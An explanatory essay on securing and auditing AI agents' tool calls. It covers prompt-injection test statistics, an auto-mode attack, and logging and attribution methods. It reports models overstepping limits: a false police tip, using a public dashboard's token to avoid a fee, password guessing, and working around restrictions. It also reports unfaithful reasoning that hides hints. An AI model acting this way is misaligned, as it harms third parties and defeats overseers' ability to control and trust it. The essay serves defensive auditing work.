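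The 59% estimate is uncertain. The 0.09% average is consistent with two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, which is the total if three models each faced all 720. With only two successes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.33%, so the chance of at least one success in 1,000 exposures could be anywhere from about 11% to more than 95%.

The true success rate could also be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the rate were 0.42%, 720 attempts would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. That rate is the conventional 95% upper confidence limit, which can be estimated by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. At 0.42%, 1,000 exposures would almost certainly include at least one success.

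Even this limit assumes the 720 attempts were independent, but they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and an attack that fails once against a model will probably fail again. The upper limit based on scenarios rather than attempts is 3 divided by 72, so up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

None of these limits applies to kinds of attack that the test left out. Within three weeks of Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time.

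A low average success rate for attacks can also hide a scenario in which the model is much weaker. In tests where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, Anthropic gave an attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 0.54% of all attempts succeeded, but every success came from a single scenario. The attacker's success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, or 15 of 200 attempts. A company can't easily tell which kind of scenario its agent resembles. Successes were less concentrated in the coding tests, where 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one.

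Anthropic points out that these attackers had an unusual advantage because they could practise on the test scenarios and try hundreds of times. Real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection with each attempt. But an attacker who finds wording that works on one shop's assistant can use it again, and perhaps on other shops' assistants that use the same model.

A model that fails rarely enough is arguably a security control. Spam filters miss some spam and banks accept some card fraud, but people still consider their checks useful. If each successful attack cost the shop one wrong $40 refund, a thousand attacks at a 0.09% failure rate would cost it $36 on average, which is less than an engineer's time would cost.

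The assumption that each failure costs $40 is weak, because an instruction reduces the number of failures but doesn't limit the harm from each one. When the model fails, it may request a $4,000 refund or send a customer's order history to a stranger. A bank that tolerates fraud usually also sets a spending limit on the card. If the host's code limited refunds, the shop could estimate its worst loss and decide whether the model's failure rate is acceptable. Without that limit, the shop would also have to rely on the model to keep the amount small.

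### Failures without an attacker

Models also exceed their instructions when nobody is trying to trick them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four categories of such cases. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages.

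The best-known case involved Haiku 4.5, one of the models in Uppala's test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report's account of it. In an automated test, the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the police's tip form, writing that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months later.

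The instructions listed several dangers but did not forbid submitting forms. A host that denied actions by default and let the model submit forms only on approved sites would have blocked the tip even if no one had foreseen it.

Better wording would not prevent every case. In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the journalist Mae Anderson (2026) mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping beforehand. Bot Mutiny describes another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. The model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.

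Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The support assistant could easily end up in the same position if the refund service rejects a refund, leaving it with an unfinished task, an error message and two other tools.

The figures in Anthropic's system card suggest that resisting attackers and respecting limits are separate abilities. The success rate of the coding attacks fell more than tenfold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 behaved less recklessly overall but ignored explicit constraints about as often as its predecessor. An early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service.

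Anthropic says that the October cases had minimal real-world impact, and cases collected by a company can't show how often such behaviour occurs. Its response is still informative, because Anthropic can train its models as well as instruct them. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic conceded that for now it cannot rely on alignment training alone. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and began moving its internal agents to infrastructure with stronger containment.

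### Keeping instructions as guidance

Instructions in an agent's prompt are still useful. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a framework paper from IBM Research, offers a way to judge how much to expect of them. It rates policies from concrete to fuzzy, based on how precisely they can be defined, and mechanisms from soft to hard, based on how firmly they enforce a policy. Hard mechanisms are deterministic, like a conventional access check, while soft ones depend on a model's output and may fail.

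There may be no hard mechanism for enforcing a fuzzy policy. A program can block every word on a forbidden list, but recognising hateful speech in general requires a model's judgement. Baracaldo considers it a mistake to use a soft mechanism for a concrete policy that code could enforce, which the paper calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Its main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes. "Make no changes" is a concrete policy, and a database account without write permission would have enforced it.

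Baracaldo suggests that developers rely on prompts to enforce policies because it is so easy. They can write any policy as a sentence in a prompt, and the result looks like enforcement. Baracaldo counts even a well-trained model and its instructions as a single layer of defence, since whatever causes the model to fail may also defeat the instructions.

The shop's instructions include both concrete and fuzzy policies. The host can enforce a concrete one, such as "Never refund more than the customer paid", by comparing two numbers. A fuzzy one, such as "Offer a refund only if the complaint seems genuine", can't be checked that way, so the shop has to leave it to the model or to an employee.

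It also makes sense to state the concrete rule in the prompt, because a model that knows the limit is less likely to propose a call that the host will reject. Uppala's results give this some support. The allowlist reduced forbidden choices in all three models, sharply in two of them. It also raised the share of permitted requests that each model handled exactly right by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points, although with 140 requests these gains may be due to chance. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request, but a couple of sentences are enough for the support assistant's three tools.

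## Why the reason for a tool call is hard to recover

Suppose the support assistant has refunded $400 on order 4417, although the employee asked for $40. An auditor can use a good log to see what the assistant called, and can compare the call with the employee's grant to check whether it had permission. Neither the log nor the comparison explains why the model wrote 400, or lets the auditor predict what it will do with the next similar ticket.

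Without that explanation, the shop can't tell which other refunds went wrong for the same reason, or whether a change to the prompt has fixed the problem.

### Why testing only samples the model's behavior

The shop's policy allows an employee to refund an order if she has its ticket open and the amount is no more than the customer paid. These two conditions make four cases, and the policy permits a refund in one. The amount can take many values, but the code only compares it with what the customer paid, so a tester needs a few values on each side of that limit and some odd ones such as "NaN". If these tests pass, the tester can be confident that the code will also apply the policy correctly to refunds nobody has requested yet.

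She can do this because the code treats all amounts under the limit alike. She can't sort tickets into groups that the model is certain to treat alike, because its rule for choosing tools is encoded in billions of weights and its input is the whole prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token tickets. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible complaints about lamps to check one by one.

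If the assistant handles 300 test tickets correctly, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate. That limit applies only to tickets like those 300. It doesn't cover tickets from a customer who is trying to get $400, or tickets that arrive after the shop redesigns its contact form.

Even a change in formatting can affect which tool an agent calls. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. In one version of the training data, they put a meaningless source tag in front of every factual question. On one set of new school-level mathematics problems, the resulting agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4%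 without it, so checking only the final answers would hardly have revealed the problem.

Yang and colleagues planted this association deliberately, and it did not always form. Tags that suggested programming had little effect when attached to the mathematics problems, apparently because the agent never learned to use the code tool well. Penalizing unnecessary tool calls during training removed the effect. But a shop that rents a model can't inspect its training data for accidental associations, so it would have to guess which irrelevant features of a ticket to test.

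Better tests can narrow down the reason for a tool choice. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) proposes adding a decoy tool that matches the right one except for a property that makes it wrong for the task. The shop could add a second refund tool that requires a key the assistant doesn't have. If the assistant chose it, the developer would learn that the model didn't account for the requirement, which is more useful than knowing only that it chose badly. The result would still apply only to the tickets in the test.

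### The same request can produce different calls

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the host's software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At ordinary settings, the same request can lead to different tool calls. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 office tasks ten times on each of six models at a temperature of 1. On a scale where 1 means identical across runs, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. For deliberately vague requests, the argument score fell to 0.52.

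Yagubyan found no link between varying arguments and failed tasks, and much of the variation was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. These findings are less reassuring for a refund tool, where the argument is an amount of money.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

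The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the server divides up the long sums inside the model, which can change the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different word. Many engineers blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines showed that this is not the main reason, since repeating one multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

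Agents amplify these differences because each tool result becomes part of the next prompt. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the same 500 tasks, depending on the run.

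An overall score can hide this variation. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave small models simulated clinical tasks, such as ordering tests and medication, and ran each task five times. An 8-billion-parameter model at temperature 0.7 placed an order at least once in 43 tasks. Its orders differed between runs in all 43, and in 26 it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures even though the orders differed. These were compressed models that a hospital could run on its own hardware, so the rates are weak evidence about leading models, but a pass-or-fail test of a larger agent could hide the same kind of variation.

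Engineers can largely fix the rounding problem. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size made no difference, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) later tested the deterministic modes of two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang. With one small model, Gemma 3 4B, every configuration still gave different token scores in some cases, such as when the server split up the prompt differently. The paper's own program gave matching scores in all 5,488 comparisons. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the dependence on batch size with 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

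Repeatable runs would let the auditor replay the $400 refund exactly, but they would not make the model predictable on new tickets. Qin and colleagues define determinism as identical output for the same prompt under a fixed model and configuration. A ticket with one changed word is a different prompt, so determinism in this sense does not guarantee that the model will handle it the same way.

### Updates and earlier tests

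Test results also expire when the underlying model changes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a customer contact center product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Its developers have had to replace the model roughly every 12 months because the provider withdraws the old one.

A better model can still fail where the old one succeeded. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, depending on the pair of models, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu tried several measurements for predicting which correct answers an update would turn wrong, and none worked best for every task and update. They did not test tool calls, but nothing in their results suggests that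 a shop could tell which of its old test tickets are safe to skip.

Running each test ticket once after an update isn't enough either, because an answer can change or stay the same by chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements on open models in which a single run per question missed 42% of the questions whose answers had reliably changed. Its own comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol used 50 runs per model on each of 900 questions to separate real changes from noise. At that rate, the shop's 300 test tickets would require 15,000 runs for each new version.

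Behavior can also change without any announced replacement, because providers can point an existing model name at a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between two tests run two months apart under the same model name.

Pinning a model version helps, but the software that serves the model can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a pinned model's behavior drifted between June and August. In June the model used extended reasoning in 59% of runs, but when the researchers later tried to recreate that set-up, it did so in every run. The study recommends recording dates and samples of behavior as well as the model's name.

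The shop also changes its assistant. Adding a fourth tool or rewriting one tool's description changes the prompt for every ticket, so the earlier tests were, strictly speaking, run on a different system.

### What the model's stated reasoning is worth

The employee could ask the assistant why it issued the $400 refund, but its answer would be another prediction, based on much the same conversation that she can read herself. The text a model writes before it acts, called its chain of thought, looks like better evidence. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what influenced the model's answer.

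The usual test is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, in a study that Young describes in *Lie to Me* (2026). They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, including an answer the user seemed to favor, a visual pattern, and information the model should not have had. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so an auditor can't treat detail as a sign of honesty. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

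Both of those models date from early 2025, and results vary widely with the model and the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used a different set of cues and reports an acknowledgement rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is also hard, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

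Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the shop keeps only the assistant's closing message to the employee, it may discard the more informative part, the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to an agent's situation. The study tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Either the user's message or a tool result included material that revealed the user's own views. Among the answers that followed those views, the study counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to follow them.

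In an experiment by Gema and colleagues, all 15 models reported a decision to use the material less often when it came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. An agent gets much of its information from tools, so its reasoning may be least complete about the text that an outsider is most likely to have written. The experiment is limited as evidence about tool selection because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and measured how the model answered afterwards. Whether a model reports a decision to use the material also does not prove what caused its answer.

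Stated reasoning is still useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model probably depends on the text it writes when working through a long calculation, but it can copy $400 from a ticket without writing anything first.

An auditor can use the model's reasoning as a lead. If it contains the sentence "The ticket says the agreed refund is $400", she can check the ticket. But the ticket may still have influenced the call even if the reasoning mentions only the employee's request.

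### Tracing a call through the history

The shop can test a suspected cause. In a copy of the system that pays out no money, it could run the assistant 20 times on the original ticket and 20 times with the sentence about $400 removed. If the assistant refunds $400 in most of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, the sentence made the difference. This is stronger evidence than anything the model writes about itself. The test requires the complete prompt and access to the same version of the model, and someone has to suspect the right sentence. Removing each step of a long history in turn takes many runs.

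In September 2026, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues published a faster method in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. They point out that one action can have several bases, so an auditor has to specify what she wants explained. In their example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. It chose the cancellation tool because of the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but it took the reservation number from the customer's original request. Similarly, the support assistant called `issue_refund` because the employee asked for a refund, but it took the figure of 400 from the ticket. An auditor who asked only what led to the call might get the employee's request as the answer and miss the attack.

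Their system takes the history, the action and a question in ordinary language. It returns the step where the relevant basis first appeared and the later steps that carried it forward. It works without access to the model that acted:

1. A small open model reads the history and compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the part in question, such as a refund without the amount of $400.
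2. The system calculates how sensitive that comparison is to each token in the history. It gives token *i* the score *wᵢ* = *aᵢ* · exp(*Rᵢ*/*τ*), where *aᵢ* is the sensitivity, *Rᵢ* is the token's similarity to the auditor's question, and a smaller *τ* makes similarity count for more.
3. It combines the token scores for each step, with an adjustment for length, and ranks the steps.
4. Three small models do this separately. If they agree on the top step, the system accepts it. Otherwise another language model chooses among their leading candidates.

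To test it, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,396 questions about recorded runs, mostly of GPT-4.1, in simulated customer service and in a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. GPT-5.6 drafted the reference answers, and people checked them. On the 1,041 questions in the main test, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time. The best general model they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4% when they gave it the history and asked it directly. The averages conceal large differences between types of question:

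| What the auditor asks | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did this argument value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The system is weakest at tracing an argument value to its origin, which matters most for the $400 refund. In 73.3% of its errors on argument values, it chose a later mention of the value instead of the first. If the assistant had repeated the $400 figure in a note before issuing the refund, the system might well point to the note rather than the customer's ticket. General models newer than Sonnet 4.6 would probably do better, but a host that labels each value with its origin as it arrives would not have to infer the origin afterwards.

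The high scores for unsafe actions may be partly due to the benchmark, where the cause is often a planted instruction that stands out from its surroundings. The reference answers are also somewhat uncertain. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of them because another step was a plausible source, and settled those cases by discussion.

Liu and colleagues state that their method traces the visible history and does not identify causes inside the model that acted. In their results, some small models that were worse at reproducing the original agent's actions were better at finding the annotated sources. The method therefore seems to recover what a careful reader would identify as the basis for a call, which may not be what caused the model to make it. They recommend using the method to support human judgement in consequential audits.

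### Whether people are any easier to audit

People can't always explain their decisions either. A clerk who refunds $400 after reading a customer's letter may say that the customer seemed honest, when he was really tired and wanted to close the ticket. His manager can't look inside his head to check. A model is easier to study in one respect, because a tester can give it the same letter twenty times, each time as if it were new, which isn't possible with the clerk.

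Opacity alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a model's judgement. But a clerk's five-year record is evidence of how the same person will act tomorrow, while a model's record may not apply to its next version. The clerk also remembers the case and can face consequences for lying about it. Even so, employers limit the refunds he can issue instead of relying on his explanations.

The shop can also enforce the refund limit in code instead of relying on the clerk or the model, and an auditor can read that code before anyone requests a refund.

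## What a record of tool calls can prove

The auditor needs a record of the assistant's tool calls to find out what happened on order 4417. If the shop recorded the right things at the time, she can establish what the assistant did, whether the shop's policy allowed it, and which person or program was responsible.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a system auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to settle these questions afterwards. Auditability depends on the whole system, including the host, the tools and the logs. The shop can't get it by switching to a better model, because a system that kept poor records would be unauditable even if its model never made a mistake.

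### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a list of five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the verdict ("comply" or "violate"), r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part requires something different from the record.

To fill in s, the auditor needs a record with enough detail to reconstruct each relevant action, a property called action recoverability. Nian and colleagues separately measure whether an action appears in the record and how many of the necessary fields are present. A log that listed every `issue_refund` call but left out the amounts would score 100% on the first measure and badly on the second.

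Lifecycle coverage concerns the events around the action, such as rejected attempts, retries and approvals. Suppose the log contains only a successful $60 refund on order 4417, for which the customer paid $60. The assistant may have requested $60 straight away, or it may have requested $400, been rejected, and tried smaller amounts until the host accepted one. An auditor would want to know which happened, but couldn't find out from a log of only successful calls.

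Policy checkability means that a program can decide from the record whether the system complied with a rule. The record may show compliance, show a violation or leave the matter undecidable. If the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100 and its log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the manager never approved the $400 refund or nobody wrote the approval down. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that the record never includes, no number of additional log entries will make the rule checkable. They cover only rules that a machine can check, not fuzzy ones such as "offer a refund only if the complaint seems genuine".

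Responsibility attribution requires a record of the full chain from the employee through the assistant to the refund service. Evidence integrity requires some assurance that nobody has altered the record, and the other four conditions are of little use without it.

Nian and colleagues argue that any of the five can fail while the rest hold, but they do not formally prove that the list is complete. They also let each organization decide what score it needs on each measure.

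### A record of one refund

Suppose the shop's host checks only that an order belongs to the ticket the employee has open, so the $400 refund went through. A conventional log at the refund service might hold this:

```
2026-11-30T10:42:07Z POST /refunds order=4417 amount=400.00 client=support-desk status=200
```

This record gives the time, the order, the amount, the program that sent the request and a success code. That is enough to balance the accounts, but an auditor needs a record more like the one below, which the host could write when it handles the call.

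| Field | Entry | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| User | employee-27 | Who was using the support desk |
| Agent | support-assistant, acting for employee-27 | That software made the call |
| Model version | example-model-2026-09-14 | Which model to use in a replay |
| Tool version | issue_refund 3.1 | Which definition the model read and which code ran |
| Arguments | order_id "4417", amount 400 | What the assistant requested |
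| Source of order_id | Open ticket, supplied by the host | That the model did not choose the order |
| Source of amount | Model output; "400" appears in the ticket but not in the employee's request | Where to look for the cause |
| Rule applied | Order matches open ticket, version 7 | What the host checked |
| Decision | Allow | Whether the check passed |
| Approval | None requested | That no person confirmed the amount |
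| Result | Success, reference R-88213 | Which payment to look for |

The host should also record the earlier `lookup_order` call with its result, which shows that the customer paid $60. The auditor can then conclude that the refund broke the shop's policy and that the host's rule never compared the amount with the price. She can recommend adding that comparison without knowing why the model wrote 400.

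The source of the amount is the hardest entry to fill in. The host can record where the order number came from because it supplied the number. The model wrote the amount, so the host can only search the conversation for the same figure, and a match doesn't prove that the model took it from there. A reliable entry requires a system that tracks each value from its origin.

Correctly tracing the refund amount to its source doesn't show that the amount was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey published in June 2026 by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, separates what influenced an action from what supports it. It represents an agent's run as a graph, called its execution provenance, in which labelled links connect documents, tool calls, results and claims. A false item in an agent's memory may cause an action without supporting it. Similarly, the ticket may have led to the $400 refund,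 but a customer's statement is not evidence that the shop agreed to pay $400. The auditor would need to find the agreement, perhaps in an earlier staff message.

### Whether the employee or the assistant acted

The refund service's log records `support-desk` as the client. If employees can also issue refunds by hand through the same application and credential, those refunds produce identical log entries, so the auditor can't tell whether the employee typed $400 or the assistant chose it. Giving the assistant the employee's own credential would make the log more misleading, because it would attribute to her an amount she never entered. Her manager might blame her for the assistant's mistake, and a dishonest employee could blame the assistant for a refund she issued herself.

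Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe the same weakness in logs of payments, which typically record that a payment happened without linking it to what the user wanted or approved. Their sample record has two identity fields. With the shop's names filled in, they would read:

```json
{
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "support-assistant" },
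  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "employee-27" }
}
```

For a refund issued by hand, the actor would be the employee. These fields are useful only if the assistant has its own credential, so that the refund service can verify the caller instead of copying a name from the request. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each service to record the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported.

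They also propose recording each change in permissions separately, with the old permissions, the new ones and the event that caused the change. If a manager raised the assistant's refund limit at 10:50, the auditor could see that the higher limit was not yet in force at 10:42.

Even if the shop knows that the assistant made the call, it still has to decide what each person involved should have done before it can assign blame. The employee delegated the task, the customer supplied the figure, and a developer wrote a rule with no maximum.

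### Records that reveal tampering

Someone who issued an improper refund may want to change the log afterwards. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on four levels:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- At level 2, a chain of hashes links the entries.
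- At level 3, digital signatures also let an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that wrote them.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whatever the length of the input, and changing a single digit of the input gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format, defines it this way:

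prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS is a standard way to write out a record so that the same contents always produce the same bytes, and "hex" means the result is written in hexadecimal digits.

Suppose record 2 holds the $400 refund and someone changes the amount to $40. When the auditor recomputes the hash of record 2, it no longer matches the one stored in record 3. That person could correct the hash in record 3, but this would change record 3's own hash, which would no longer match the one stored in record 4. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later record.

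A person who controls the whole log can change a record and recompute the hashes, since computing hashes requires no secret. They can also delete the last few records, which leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent. Sharif therefore recommends storing a final hash for each session in a separate append-only system, and allows each record to carry a digital signature. Creating a signature requires a secret key, so someone who can edit the log but lacks the key can't forge one.

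What the records can prove depends on who holds the signing key. In Sharif's format, records are signed with the agent's own key, so an attacker who takes over the program holding that key can sign false ones. Kuehlewind and Birkholz leave the records to a separate auditing service, which signs them with its own key. They argue that an agent's log of itself can be useful but can't serve as proof to a third party.

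Hashes and signatures don't make a record true. If the host requested a $400 refund and wrote $40 in its log, the chain would protect the false entry just as it would a correct one. The chain also can't reveal a call that the host never recorded. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log protects it only from then on, because someone may already have altered it.

Privacy rules can make a well-protected log less informative. To keep personal data out of the log, Sharif's format stores a hash of a tool's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. An auditor couldn't read an amount such as $400 from that record, but she could guess the arguments and check whether their hash matches. An outsider could do the same, so a plain hash hides little when there are few plausible values. Any readable copy has to go in a separate system, and the audit then depends on that system too.

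When someone has a right to have their data erased, Sharif's format replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the old hash, and checking programs accept the resulting mismatch. The chain alone can't show whether a record was erased lawfully or to hide a refund, so the shop would need to keep evidence of the erasure request elsewhere.

### Gaps between logs

The information in the sample record comes from three programs. The chat application has the employee's request, the host has the model's call and the rule the host applied to it, and the refund service has the payment. To join their records, the auditor needs an identifier that appears in all three. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose passing a trace identifier with each request so that every program can record it.

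Separate logs can also be checked against each other. If the host recorded $40 and the refund service recorded $400, the auditor would know that something went wrong between them. This check fails if the service's operator refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design solves neither problem.

Logs are harder to match when an agent runs commands on a computer. In August 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) compared three records of the same tool calls in Claude Code on Windows: the traffic between the host and the model, the host's own log, and the operating system's record of the programs that started. The first two shared an identifier for each call. The operating system's record lacked that identifier and contained about 900 events for a session with one tool call. Holmwood could match it to the other two only because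 he had put a marker in the command.

The contents also differed. The host logged the command the model had requested but wrapped it in more code before running it. If part of a command was a placeholder, the log kept the placeholder, while the operating system recorded the value that replaced it. In one run, the host also started 26 programs on its own that appeared in neither of the other two records.

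Holmwood then connected a tool that did nothing except report success, and the host's log recorded a successful call. The "success" in the refund record is likewise only what the refund service returned. The auditor should look for payment R-88213 in the bank's records before concluding that the customer received $400.

Holmwood assumed an attacker with full access to the computer and designed his cases to make the records disagree, so his results don't show how often records disagree in ordinary use. He tested one product on one operating system. He doesn't recommend relying on the operating system's record alone, since it doesn't include the user's request and so can't show what anyone intended.

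### Whether good records are practical

Few published systems protect their records against tampering. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of such protection. They selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points and had no independent reviewer check their classifications, so they may have missed some. Nian and colleagues found similar results in a smaller comparison, where only two approaches had this protection.

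Nian and colleagues also scanned six prominent open-source agent projects for weaknesses. Their program, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings and rated 44% of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it. A refund function with this flaw would pay any amount the model entered.

These findings are indirect evidence about auditability, because the scanner looked for security flaws and did not measure the five conditions. The total may also be inflated. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner automatically classified 615 of its 680 initial findings on OpenClaw as likely false positives.

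There is better evidence that a host can keep good records without much delay. Another of the group's programs, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it executes, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It also writes a signed and hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of calls it was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the added delay.

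Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. With only 48 attacks, this result is consistent with a true miss rate of around 6%. Aegis's records identify the program that made a call more reliably than they identify the people and agents who delegated the work, so they are only partial evidence of who acted.

If part of the log is missing, an auditor can sometimes recover a little of it. Nian and colleagues tested a method that adds a hidden statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, which lets someone with the key later identify which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens correctly. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5% at identifying agents, although other methods scored no more than 4.2%. The shop would have to install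 this method before anything went wrong, and it can't restore a refund amount or an approval that left no trace.

The same research group built all three programs and has not yet fully audited a working system with known violations. The 8.3-millisecond figure is good evidence that detailed records need not slow an agent down much, but no one has tested whether an auditor could reach a sound verdict from those records.

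### Draft standards and European law

Companies that want a common format for these records can work from existing proposals, but none of them is a finished standard. Sharif's format and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture are both Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lasts for at most six months unless its authors update or replace it. Sharif's March version expired on 29 September 2026, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's May version expired on 19 November. Sharif specifies fields in detail, while Kuehlewind and Birkholz mostly describe who should record what and call their field names placeholders.

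The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs for high-risk AI systems, which include AI used in certain regulated products and in sensitive areas such as recruitment. A shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants could.

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use such a system to keep any logs they control. *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

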